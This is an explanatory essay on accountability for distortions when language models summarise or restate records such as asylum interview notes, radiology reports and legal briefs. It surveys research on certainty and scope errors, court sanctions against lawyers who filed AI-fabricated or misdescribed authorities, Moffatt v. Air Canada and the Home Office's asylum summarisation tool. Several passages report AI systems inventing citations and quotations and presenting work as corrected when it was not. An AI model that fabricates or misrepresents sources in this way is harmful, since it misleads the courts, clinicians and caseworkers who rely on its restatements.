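# Who is accountable when an AI system restates a record and changes it

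## What it means for a restatement to change a record

A record is a document or recording, such as a court judgment, a medical note or an interview transcript, that others rely on as the authoritative account of something. A restatement is any new wording of what a record contains, whether a summary, a paraphrase or a drafted note. Clerks, junior lawyers and doctors have always written restatements. Courts, hospitals and government departments now give some of that work to large language models, programs that generate text a word or so at a time. Their restatements usually read well, but some contain a distortion, a difference in meaning from the record that someone reading only the restatement would not notice. There are four views on who should be accountable for a distortion. Some people would hold the signer accountable, the professional who approves the text and puts their name to it.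 Others would hold the deployer accountable, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, or the supplier, the company that makes the system or offers it to others. A fourth group thinks nobody new needs to be accountable, because summarising is clerical work.

### An invented example

The following record and summary are invented. The note of an asylum interview reads:

> The applicant said two men followed her home on 3 March. She thought they might be police. She did not report it, because her brother had been arrested after complaining.

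An AI system's summary of the note reads:

> Two police officers followed her home on 3 March. She did not report it.

The summary is grammatical, mostly accurate and less than half as long as the record. But it states as fact who the men were, which was in doubt in the record, and it omits the reason for the applicant's silence. It also omits the words "the applicant said", so her testimony reads as a statement of what happened.

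An official deciding whether to believe her will compare what she says on different occasions and ask whether she behaved as a frightened person might. Suppose she says at a later hearing that she never knew who the men were. That is consistent with the original note, but to an official who has read only the summary, it would look as if she had changed her story. Her failure to report the incident makes sense if the official knows about the brother, but can otherwise look like indifference. The summary's false certainty could also help her, because an asylum claim often depends on whether the state is behind the threat. In that case, the official would be giving weight to something she never said. The section on deployers discusses the British Home Office's trial of a tool that summarises asylum interviews.

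### Kinds of distortion

Researchers who study automatic summaries have drawn up many overlapping lists of errors. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) gathers more than a dozen types from earlier work, including errors of negation, number, time and pronoun. Eight classes cover most of the errors that matter in trusted records. The examples below extend the same invented applicant's file.

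| Class | Record | Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | She thought they might be police. | They were police. |
| Scope | Officers in her district sometimes took bribes. | The police take bribes. |
| Number or date | The men followed her on 3 March. | The men followed her on 13 March. |
| Who did what | Her brother complained, and officers arrested him. | She complained, and officers arrested her. |
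| Cause | She moved in April. Her landlord had sold the flat. | She moved in April because of the men. |
| Order of events | She applied for a passport. A week later the men followed her. | After the men followed her, she applied for a passport. |
| Altered quotation | "I was afraid to go back." | "I refused to go back." |
| Omission | She did not report it, because officers had arrested her brother. | She did not report it. |

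Recent research has looked most closely at changes in certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to reword single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Another model, whose judgments they had compared with those of 129 people, then decided which version of each sentence sounded more certain. One radiology report listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. Most of the models made statements more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. How often certainty changed depended heavily on the task. It changed in 24% to 38% of paraphrased radiology sentences, but in only 2% to 5% of sentences when the models reworked whole reports, though the method used for whole reports was less thoroughly validated.

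*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) examined whether models drop uncertainty when they restate hospital documents, where "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan and "pneumonia" for immediate treatment. Three models summarised the documents for other clinicians and rewrote them for patients. The models turned roughly two in five of the findings they kept into definite statements. That figure is rough because simple matching rules picked out the findings, and over a third of them contained plain negations such as "no evidence of" rather than doubts.

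Spoken expressions of doubt seem especially likely to be lost in a summary. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) studied Japanese YouTube videos and found that summarising the transcripts tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal expressions of uncertainty held steady or rose slightly. Because interviews and consultations consist of talk, much of the doubt in them is expressed conversationally. *TofuEval* (2024), a test of dialogue summaries, describes an error closely related to the certainty error, called "stating opinion-as-fact", in which the summary presents somebody's opinion as true. Dropping "the applicant said" is an example of this error.

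A scope error occurs when a restatement leaves out the limits on the original statement. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three models did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The equivalent in law would be restating a ruling on one statute as a rule for all statutes.

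A restatement can reverse who did what just by changing the order of the words. *CONFIT* (2021) gives the example of "Mohit asked Darlene about the test", which a model rendered as Darlene asking Mohit. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (2024) explains that errors of cause and sequence lie in the link between two statements, each of which may be accurate. *TofuEval* includes a case in which "make a recommendation" becomes "make a request". Some readers would accept that change in a paraphrase, but nobody should accept it in a quotation, because readers take quoted words to be exact.

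Omission is the hardest class of change to define, because every summary leaves things out. When Du and colleagues tested models without special instructions, the models kept only 33% to 55% of the marked findings, though some of the dropped findings may not have been worth keeping. An omission is a distortion when the missing information is material to the decision at hand. The brother's arrest, for example, would not matter in a housing file. A check that looks only for unsupported statements would flag the mention of the police officers but miss the omitted reason. The section on measurement covers this problem.

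### Contradicting a source and adding to it

The usual division of these errors comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which uses the word "hallucination" for any part of a summary that the source does not support. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material that nobody could infer from the source. One of the test articles covered Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic error because the name and the office both came from the article. Another system called Goldsmith "Nigel", which is an extrinsic error because that name does not appear in the article.

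Later writers often simplify the contrast to contradicting the source versus adding to it. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) gives the example of an article about an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 contradicts the article, and a summary that mentions a flood adds to it. This simpler version misses errors like "two police officers", which misrepresents how sure the applicant was. She thought the men might be police and may have been right, so the phrase does not flatly contradict her, but it is still intrinsic under the 2020 definition. A sentence saying that the men wore plain clothes would be extrinsic.

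An addition can also be true, as when one system in the 2020 work correctly supplied the year of the mayoral election, which the article did not mention. Maynez and colleagues thought such additions acceptable when they are factual and improve the summary, although over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their tests were false. Those systems are long obsolete. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and readers rated the human ones higher for faithfulness. They contend that people more often add outside facts on purpose, as context, while models more often make them up. They therefore think a fair test should check whether additions are true, as well as whether the source supports them.

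A restatement of a record needs to be faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything the restatement says, whether or not the source is true. Adding correct information that the source lacks may be right for news and popular science, but it suits records badly. An interview note, for example, is evidence of what the applicant said. If a summary adds the correct name of the police unit that patrols her street, it credits her with knowledge she never showed, and an official may later ask why she cannot repeat it.

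### The path of a record

Between an event and a decision, a record passes through capture, retrieval, generation, review, filing and reuse. At capture, a person or a piece of software turns the event into text. In a clinic, this may be an AI scribe, which records the consultation and drafts the note. A date misheard here is very hard to catch afterwards, because every later comparison is with the faulty transcript.

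In retrieval, software finds the transcript, or selected passages of it, and gives the text to the model without rewording it. If the software leaves out the passage about the brother, the model cannot mention him. In generation, the model writes the new text. In review, the signer reads the draft, with or without the record alongside, then corrects and approves it.

Once a draft about a record is filed in the case file or the patient's notes, other people treat it as a record. Reuse follows when the next official or doctor, or another model, works from the filed version. Belem and colleagues simulated repeated reuse by having each model paraphrase its own output five times. With radiology sentences, the share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than the original kept rising. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five, while the share that sounded less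 certain barely changed. With scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase. Nobody corrected the text between rounds, so the experiment resembles an office where no one checks the original.

### Why rewriting can alter a fact and retrieval cannot

A search index stores text along with a list of where each word occurs. The software uses a query to find a location and returns the text stored there. The passage may be the wrong one, out of date, or misleading out of context, but the search does not change its wording, for example from "might be police" to "police officers".

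A language model takes in the record and calculates how probable each possible next word or fragment of a word is, given the record and what it has written so far. It picks one, adds it and repeats the calculation. After "Two" it may continue with "men" or with "police officers". Both fit the subject, and "police officers" avoids a further sentence about what the applicant thought. The procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the record unless somebody builds in a separate check.

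Software can summarise a text without writing anything new. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) distinguishes extractive methods, which copy sentences verbatim, from abstractive ones, which paraphrase and generalise. Two of the models tested mostly copied, and about 97% of the words in their summaries came from the source, compared with between 68% and 75% for two that rewrote more freely. A tool that copied whole sentences could not have separated "She did not report it" from the reason, because both are in the same sentence. It could still have dropped the sentence in which she wonders whether the men were police.

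A generating model can change a text's meaning even when asked to edit it lightly. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models told to make minimal edits to people's essays, or to correct only the grammar, frequently changed the writer's conclusion. Explicit instructions to keep doubts intact help. In Du and colleagues' best result with such instructions, a model gave the right level of certainty for about 63% of the findings it retained, up from less than half.

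Researchers have not settled why models lean towards certainty. Maynez and colleagues blamed part of the unfaithfulness they saw on training, which taught systems to match example summaries word by word and did not necessarily reward them for keeping to the source. Random word choice is a poor explanation, because Belem and colleagues found more distortion when they made the models always choose the most probable word. Models also seem able to recognise doubt. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a finding was, it gave the right level 78% of the time, yet it preserved that level in fewer than half of the findings it kept while summarising. The models in the Belem and Du studies came out between 2024 and 2026, and many of them are small and cheap. But size alone did not solve the problem in medical text, where Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of radiology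 sentences, against 29% for the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

### Four senses of accountability

People who argue over who is accountable for a distortion sometimes mean different things by "accountable". The duty to check applies before filing, when somebody has to compare the summary with the interview note and notice that "might be" has gone. The duty to explain applies later, when the applicant, her lawyer or a judge asks how the sentence got into the file. Answering requires knowing which tool wrote it, from what text, and who approved it. Liability for harm determines who pays damages or a fine, or faces a professional sanction, if officials wrongly refuse her claim. The duty to correct covers the file and every later document that repeated the sentence, and it can bind an organisation even when nobody was at fault.

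The duties to check a restatement, explain an error, correct it and pay for it need not fall on the same party. If a model leaves out a brother named in the record, a caseworker can find the omission by comparing two short texts, but probably cannot say why it happened. The supplier knows more about the model but may never see the file. The department that holds the file can correct it, whoever made the mistake. Showing that the caseworker should check the restatement therefore doesn't establish that the caseworker should pay for the error.

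### A warning from 1906

Courts faced this question before computers existed. An official called the Reporter of Decisions prepares the summary, known as the syllabus or headnote, that is printed above US Supreme Court opinions. In *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), the government's lawyers relied on a headnote that misstated the scope of an earlier decision, *Hawley v. Diller* (1900). The Court replied that "the headnote is not the work of the court" and gives only the reporter's understanding of the decision, for the convenience of the profession. Each syllabus now carries a warning to that effect, with a citation to *Detroit Timber*.

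The ruling in effect made the reader responsible for checking. Lawyers could accept that because they can read the opinion directly below the headnote. An official who receives an interview summary without the transcript is worse off, as is a doctor who inherits a note after somebody has deleted the recording. The Court also acknowledged that some states had statutes that set a different rule for headnotes, so even then a summary's authority depended on local law.

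## The view that the professional who signs is accountable

Lawyers sign court filings, doctors sign clinical notes and court reporters certify transcripts. People who would hold the signer accountable think that whoever approved a text should answer for any distortion in it, even if software produced the wording. Courts have developed this view most fully, because they have been applying older law to AI errors in lawyers' filings since 2023. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and similar state rules, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies that existing law supports its arguments, as far as the lawyer can tell after a reasonable inquiry.

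### Why courts look to the signer

A lawyer has the training to tell whether a decision supports an argument, and can usually find the decision within minutes. Judges and opposing lawyers depend on the lawyer to check, because they cannot read every source behind every brief. If lawyers could hand this duty to a program, the duty would protect nobody, because a program has no licence to lose and a judge cannot call it into court to explain an error.

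The American Bar Association, the main national body for US lawyers, applied this reasoning to AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Its ethics committee advised lawyers to review AI output before submitting it to a court, and to correct misstatements of law and fact as well as bad citations. For other work, the committee wrote that the level of checking "will necessarily depend on the [generative AI] tool and the specific task" (quoted in a guide for law firms by the legal software company Vaquill, 2026).

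In one of the committee's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts need not read them all if they have first compared the tool's summaries of a sample with the contracts and found them accurate. A sample can show roughly how often a tool goes wrong, but not whether it dropped a condition from the one contract that ends up in dispute. The result also may not hold for other documents, since error rates can vary widely with the task, as they did in the radiology tests by Belem and colleagues.

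In England, Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson of the High Court considered two cases together in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025). In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man cited five decisions that do not exist. She also wrote that the Housing Act 1996 required the council to house the man while it reviewed his case, when the Act only allowed it to. She denied drafting the text with AI, and the judges referred her to her regulator without settling whether she had. In the other case, a solicitor filed research that his client had done partly with AI, and many of the real decisions in it did not support the points made. The judges compared relying on such research to relying on the work of a trainee, for which the lawyer remains responsible.

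Attaching the duty to the signature is practical because nobody has to prove where an error came from. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court removed two nonexistent cases from a brief whose author denied using generative AI for that passage. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) recounts that the judges never determined how the cases got there. They referred the lawyer for possible discipline and repeated that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI. Anyone trying to hold an AI supplier liable would first have had to show that its system wrote the passage.

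### Real cases, false descriptions

Invented material gets most of the attention. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that New Mexico's highest court held a defence lawyer in contempt in September 2026 because his brief in a murder appeal contained testimony from witnesses ChatGPT had made up. Such inventions are fairly easy to expose, since a search for the case or the witness finds nothing.

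A false description of a real case is harder to spot than an invented one. The name, date and page number are correct, so someone who reads only the brief has no reason to doubt the rest. Hicks (2026) draws this distinction in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for Free Law Project, a US non-profit that runs a free database of court decisions. The project's lookup tool can confirm that a case exists, but somebody has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

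Judges now penalise lawyers for misdescribing real cases as well as for citing invented ones. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in one motion where the authorities did not support the argument, came from the wrong jurisdiction or did not contain the words quoted. According to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026), one of the two lawyers had to pay $4,000 to a legal aid charity, and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group. In Oregon, judges imposed a $10,000 sanction over a brief with at least 15 invented citations. Their list of its faults, reproduced on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), also included inaccurate accounts of what real cases stood for.

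In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), California appeal judges held that lawyers who sign briefs must read the authorities they cite and determine that each one supports the point. Another panel applied that rule in July 2026 in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, from which the magazine Reason published long extracts. The lawyer had used AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in a different trial. He meant his paralegal to check them, but she thought he had already done so. The judges ordered him to pay $1,500 and said his plan would have been inadequate even if it had worked, because State Bar guidance requires a lawyer to do the review. They also thought he should have been suspicious, because the quotations made exactly the point he wanted and he had found nothing like them when he researched the same question for the trial court.

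Some signers have left the checking to an AI system. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Anthropic's model Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Seven quotations in the filed version still either did not appear in the rulings he cited or misrepresented them. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

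*Justices ask lawyer about 'significant errors' in AI filing* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 the Supreme Court of West Virginia questioned a lawyer from the state's Northern Panhandle about "significant errors, inaccuracies, misquotes" and "fabricated" syllabus points. The state's constitution requires the court itself to prepare a syllabus, and the justices use it to announce new points of law, whereas the US Supreme Court disowned its headnotes in *Detroit Timber*. A lawyer who files a false syllabus point in West Virginia is therefore attributing a rule to the court that will read the brief. Spotlight PA (2026) reported a similar exchange in Pennsylvania, where a judge interrupted a lawyer's argument, went through the errors in his brief one by one and asked who wrote it.

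### *Leiske v. Kidd*

*Leiske v. Kidd* shows how a false description can survive a correction. The case came before Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes. It was about advancement, the payment of someone's legal costs while a case is still running. A magistrate ruled for the plaintiffs, and the defendants objected. On 22 January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers, from the prominent Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, filed a brief in response. Five days later the defendants told the court that the brief contained fabricated citations, quotations and propositions of law.

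The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, described what happened next in a letter to both sides, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026). On 28 January counsel admitted using a generative AI tool to revise the brief, attributed the failure to verify the citations to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected version. In it, he removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements. The corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, as support for the claim that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries, people with a duty to act in a company's interests, almost always have a financial stake aligned with those interests. Will pointed out that this claim does not appear in *Perconti*, which is about using corporate funds for personal benefit.

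Removing the quotation marks made the errors harder to find. Anyone can search a decision for a quoted sentence and see that it is missing. If the same sentence is presented as a paraphrase, they have to read the decision and judge whether it supports the point.

The defendants' lawyers wrote to the court again, listing the remaining errors and similar problems in another of the plaintiffs' briefs. The plaintiffs' counsel replied on 29 January that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". He complained that the other side should have raised the errors with him first, and accused it of seeking a litigation advantage. Will answered later that lawyers have nothing to negotiate when one of them has given a court false citations. She upheld the magistrate's decision on 2 February, so the plaintiffs won, but she left open whether to impose sanctions.

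In the letter, dated 1 July, Will called a lawyer's signature "a certification to the tribunal". She wrote that a lawyer cannot meet the duty of reasonable inquiry by relying on a paralegal, let alone an AI program. She ordered the signer to explain in an affidavit how he had used the tool, how the citations had been checked, and why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the propositions. He also had to say whether he had personally reviewed the decisions before filing the correction. The firm had to account for its policies and training, because Delaware's rule makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. The signer and the firm both apologised and asked not to be sanctioned, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*.

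On 13 November, Will ordered the signer to pay $2,500 personally. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used the tool to help draft and condense arguments, assigned the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. Will saw no point in requiring more AI training because he already led that training at the firm.

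Will did not penalise the firm, because she treated its safeguards as exceptional circumstances. Its policy had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output since July 2025, and over 200 of its staff had already taken its course on AI ethics when the signer filed the brief. The policy had not prevented the error, but because of it only the signer was held accountable.

Other judges have taken the same view of cosmetic corrections. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025), lawyers deleted invented cases from a brief but kept the statements of law that those cases supposedly supported. A federal judge in Oregon called this a coverup, as Vaquill recounts, and the lawyers' side eventually faced penalties and fees of about $110,000. Judges also tend to object when lawyers shift the blame. In a March 2026 ruling, which Barago discusses in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (2026),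 a court criticised lawyers for "a blame game" in which they claimed, among other things, that a clerk had filed an earlier version by mistake. A lawyer who admits an error quickly may avoid a penalty, as one did in the US District Court for the District of Delaware in August 2026. Courts therefore expect the signer of a brief to check it, explain and correct any error, and pay for it if necessary.

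### What Damien Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains the best-known public list of these cases. *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI. The list had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026 and, according to Vaquill, 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 came from the United States. It grew by an average of about five entries a day, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin had only just found. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587.

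Charlotin labels and counts the errors in many entries by type. "Fabricated" authorities do not exist, "false quotes" are words that the source does not contain, and "misrepresented" authorities are real ones that the filing describes wrongly. Pfefferkorn, who wrote about the database for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, mentions another type for decisions that later courts had overturned. One entry can have several labels. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that brought wide attention to invented citations, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Other entries record no fabrication, including one for a New York lawyer whom a court publicly censured over three misrepresented cases.

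An analysis in Social Science Space found that, up to December 2025, fabricated citations were the most common type of AI error in court cases, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. That order probably reflects what courts notice. An opponent or judge can easily find that a cited case doesn't exist, but must read a real case to discover that it was misdescribed. The ranking is therefore poor evidence of which error AI systems make more often.

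Charlotin also acknowledges that he tracks decisions and not filings, so an error nobody noticed never enters the list. He includes some decisions in which AI use was only an allegation, which he describes as a judgment call. When Vaquill went through the 587 US entries involving lawyers, the column for the AI tool read "Implied" in 321 and "Unidentified" in 145. Only 116 recorded a professional sanction, because the list also includes warnings. Doubt about whether AI caused the error matters most for misrepresented cases. Long before AI, lawyers were overstating what cases decided, and a misdescribed case is weaker evidence of a language model than an invented one.

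The database cannot show whether punishing signers works, because nobody knows how many errors lawyers would have filed without the threat of sanctions. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October. A law journal article by Rodriguez (2026) questions whether Rule 11 can deter lawyers from filing hallucinated material. The rise seems to support that doubt, but use of AI also grew quickly over the same period. Brinsa cites a Stanford estimate that the share of lawyers' complaints in Santa Clara County, California, that showed signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026.

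### Judges and certified transcripts

Judges also sign documents, and their rulings become records that others use. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, ruling on a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix, had misstated the outcomes of real cases and quoted words that did not appear in them. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had blocked a state law against diversity programmes, and his order named people who were not parties to the case and relied on statements not in the case file.

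Both judges later traced the errors to AI in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, against office policy. One of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity to pull together information from the case file. Both judges wrote that the drafts, which carried their signatures, had gone out before the usual review.

Rule 11 applies to the people who file papers with a court, not to the judge who rules on them. A bill introduced in New York on 16 November 2026 would, as Brinsa describes it, make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use fabricated authority that was material to a ruling. The bill also covers materially false descriptions of real decisions, the error that remained after the correction in *Leiske*.

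In July 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that an Indiana judge had found AI errors in a certified transcript. A certified transcript is the official text of what people said in court, and appeal judges normally work from it. Whoever certifies it vouches for the words, much as a lawyer does by signing a brief. If a brief misdescribes a decision, anyone can look up the decision, but a transcript is itself the record, so correcting an error in it depends on somebody having kept the audio or remembering what the witness said.

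### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish supplied the main objection to blaming the signer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a moral crumple zone, protecting the technology by taking the blame, despite perhaps having had little control over what the system did. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Investigators blamed the operators, although a light on the control panel had led them to think that a stuck-open valve was closed.

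A caseworker who must approve dozens of AI summaries a day could be in a similar position. She did not choose the tool and cannot see how it works, and she may not have time to open the transcripts. Because she signs each summary, the department can blame her for errors and has less reason to fix the tool. The case for holding the signer accountable depends on her being able to read the source, and she can't do that if her employer leaves no time for it. A later section covers how well people catch errors when they do have time.

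Defenders of signer accountability reply that the signer can decline to use the tool. That seems right for most of the lawyers in these cases. The signer in *Leiske* chose a tool that his firm had not approved for general use. The lawyer in *Del Biaggio* added AI quotations to a brief when he had no time to check them. Either lawyer could have read the cases or left them out.

The reply is weaker for people whose employers have built the tool into the job. Even lawyers may come under pressure to use AI. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reported that a British legal taskforce had warned in July 2026 that lawyers could be liable for declining to use it. A signer who has to use the tool can still refuse to sign until they have read the source. But reading the source takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, and a junior doctor or caseworker may not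 be free to insist on it.

Some judges have made allowances for signers with little control. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was local counsel, who files papers in a district for lawyers from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The District of Columbia's highest local court wrote in 2026 that "every firm attorney who signed the brief bears some responsibility". Judge Stephen Glickman wrote separately to urge a narrower reading, according to ComplexDiscovery.

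An error can also harm people who had no control over it. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an appeal by two people who had accused their uncle of mismanaging family trusts. Their lawyer's briefs were full of misquoted and nonexistent authorities he had obtained from AI, as ElderLawAnswers' *Appeal of Trust Dispute Dismissed for Fake AI Citations* recounts. He paid the other side $17,200, but his clients lost their appeal. Two justices dissented in part, mainly because they thought the dismissal punished the clients for something that was their lawyer's responsibility, according to Lowering the Bar's *The Mistake Will Not Recur [Until Two Sentences From Now]*.

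## The view that the organisation using the system is accountable

Elish's objection to blaming the signer also supports holding the organisation using the system accountable, because the organisation controls most of what determines whether anyone catches a distortion. It chooses the system and the records that go into it. It also sets how many cases an employee must finish in a week, which limits how long she can spend comparing a summary with its source. If the system saves time, the organisation benefits. A public body often has power over the person in the record as well. An asylum applicant, for example, cannot take her claim to a different ministry.

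Drawing on 17 years in British policing and safeguarding, Hopkins adds in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* that only the organisation can see a pattern of errors. Reviewers usually leave no trace of the mistakes they fix, so a poor tool can look reliable unless the employer counts the corrections. Hopkins concludes that "a supplier cannot carry a public duty" and that frontline staff should not have to bear the institution's risk personally.

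### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on this point concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt asked it about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement fares, which said customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt applied after his flight and did not get a refund.

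In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Jake Moffatt, a customer, about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link in the chatbot's answer, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

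The airline's page was the record here, and the chatbot restated it incorrectly, though the correct text was one click away. In *Detroit Timber* the correct text was just as easy to reach, and the US Supreme Court expected lawyers to read it. A tribunal can reasonably expect less checking from a grieving customer than from a lawyer.

*Moffatt* does not bind other courts, and its legal basis, negligent misrepresentation, protects someone who relied on a false statement. The official relies on the summary of an asylum interview, but the applicant never sees it and so does not rely on it herself. She would need other legal grounds. In Britain these come mainly from public law, which governs how officials make decisions, and from data protection law.

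### The Home Office's pilot

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, uses a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation. It uses a language model to write a short summary of the transcript of an applicant's main interview for the caseworker who decides the claim. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the caseworker may not have conducted the interview. A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises information about conditions in applicants' countries.

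The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of the summarising tool in two decision-making units. In May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers used it and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Caseworkers who had summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The Home Office cautioned that participants reported the data themselves and that it had picked the units because they were available.

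Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the ordinary way. Only 26 users answered a survey after the first phase, and about six of them (23%) said they were not fully confident in the summaries. Most respondents thought the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information.

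Specialists found 9% of the summaries, about one in eleven, unfit to use. The Home Office has not published the types of error, so a wrong date and a missing account of torture may have counted equally. It also has not published the specialists' marking standard for the pilot, or said whether two specialists would have agreed. Distortions may have been more common than 9% if the specialists missed small changes such as the loss of "might be", though harmful distortions may have been rarer if some of the faults were trivial.

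The specialists' screening also weakens the pilot's most reassuring result. Quality reviewers upheld a similar proportion of decisions in both groups and attributed none of the failures to the tool. But the caseworkers in the pilot received only summaries that a specialist had already passed, whereas in live use specialists have checked only a sample.

To keep the pilot technically simple, the designers left out references to where in the transcript each statement came from. Caseworkers who doubted a sentence had to search for its source, and some said this reduced the time they saved.

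The Home Office also decides how much pressure caseworkers are under. *An inspection of asylum casework*, which the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration published in 2026, found that the department had raised productivity targets in July 2025, when no core unit was meeting its quality target. In a survey that month, 84% of the caseworkers who responded believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. Caseworkers typically left the job after about 11 months. These findings predate the tool's general release and are not about AI, but they describe the staff who now have to notice the tool's mistakes.

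The inspectors also found it hard to establish who in the department was responsible for quality, and staff did not know either. This is a problem for holding the deployer accountable, because a rule that makes "the Home Office" responsible for a distortion may leave every official free to assume that someone else is responsible.

### Live use since April 2026

The Home Office began using the tool on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the responsible minister, Alex Norris (2026). Most of what the public knows about its performance since then comes from the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. With the help of two MPs, the group spent six months questioning ministers and filing freedom of information requests. Its report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October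 2026, identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The tool's error rates may therefore be a poor guide to those of newer models, although the deployer chooses which model to use.

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an article from a British immigration law service, 22% failed the first review. Specialists then examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30, or 15% of the whole sample. The Open Rights Group called both failure rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

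The comparison is less clear than it looks because the specialists may have applied a different standard. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the Home Office's description of the current standard. A summary fails if specialists think it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary omits the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail on relevance alone. In the pilot, missing information was a reason for removing a summary. A summary that left out the arrest of the invented applicant's brother might now pass if specialists still found it consistent and useful.

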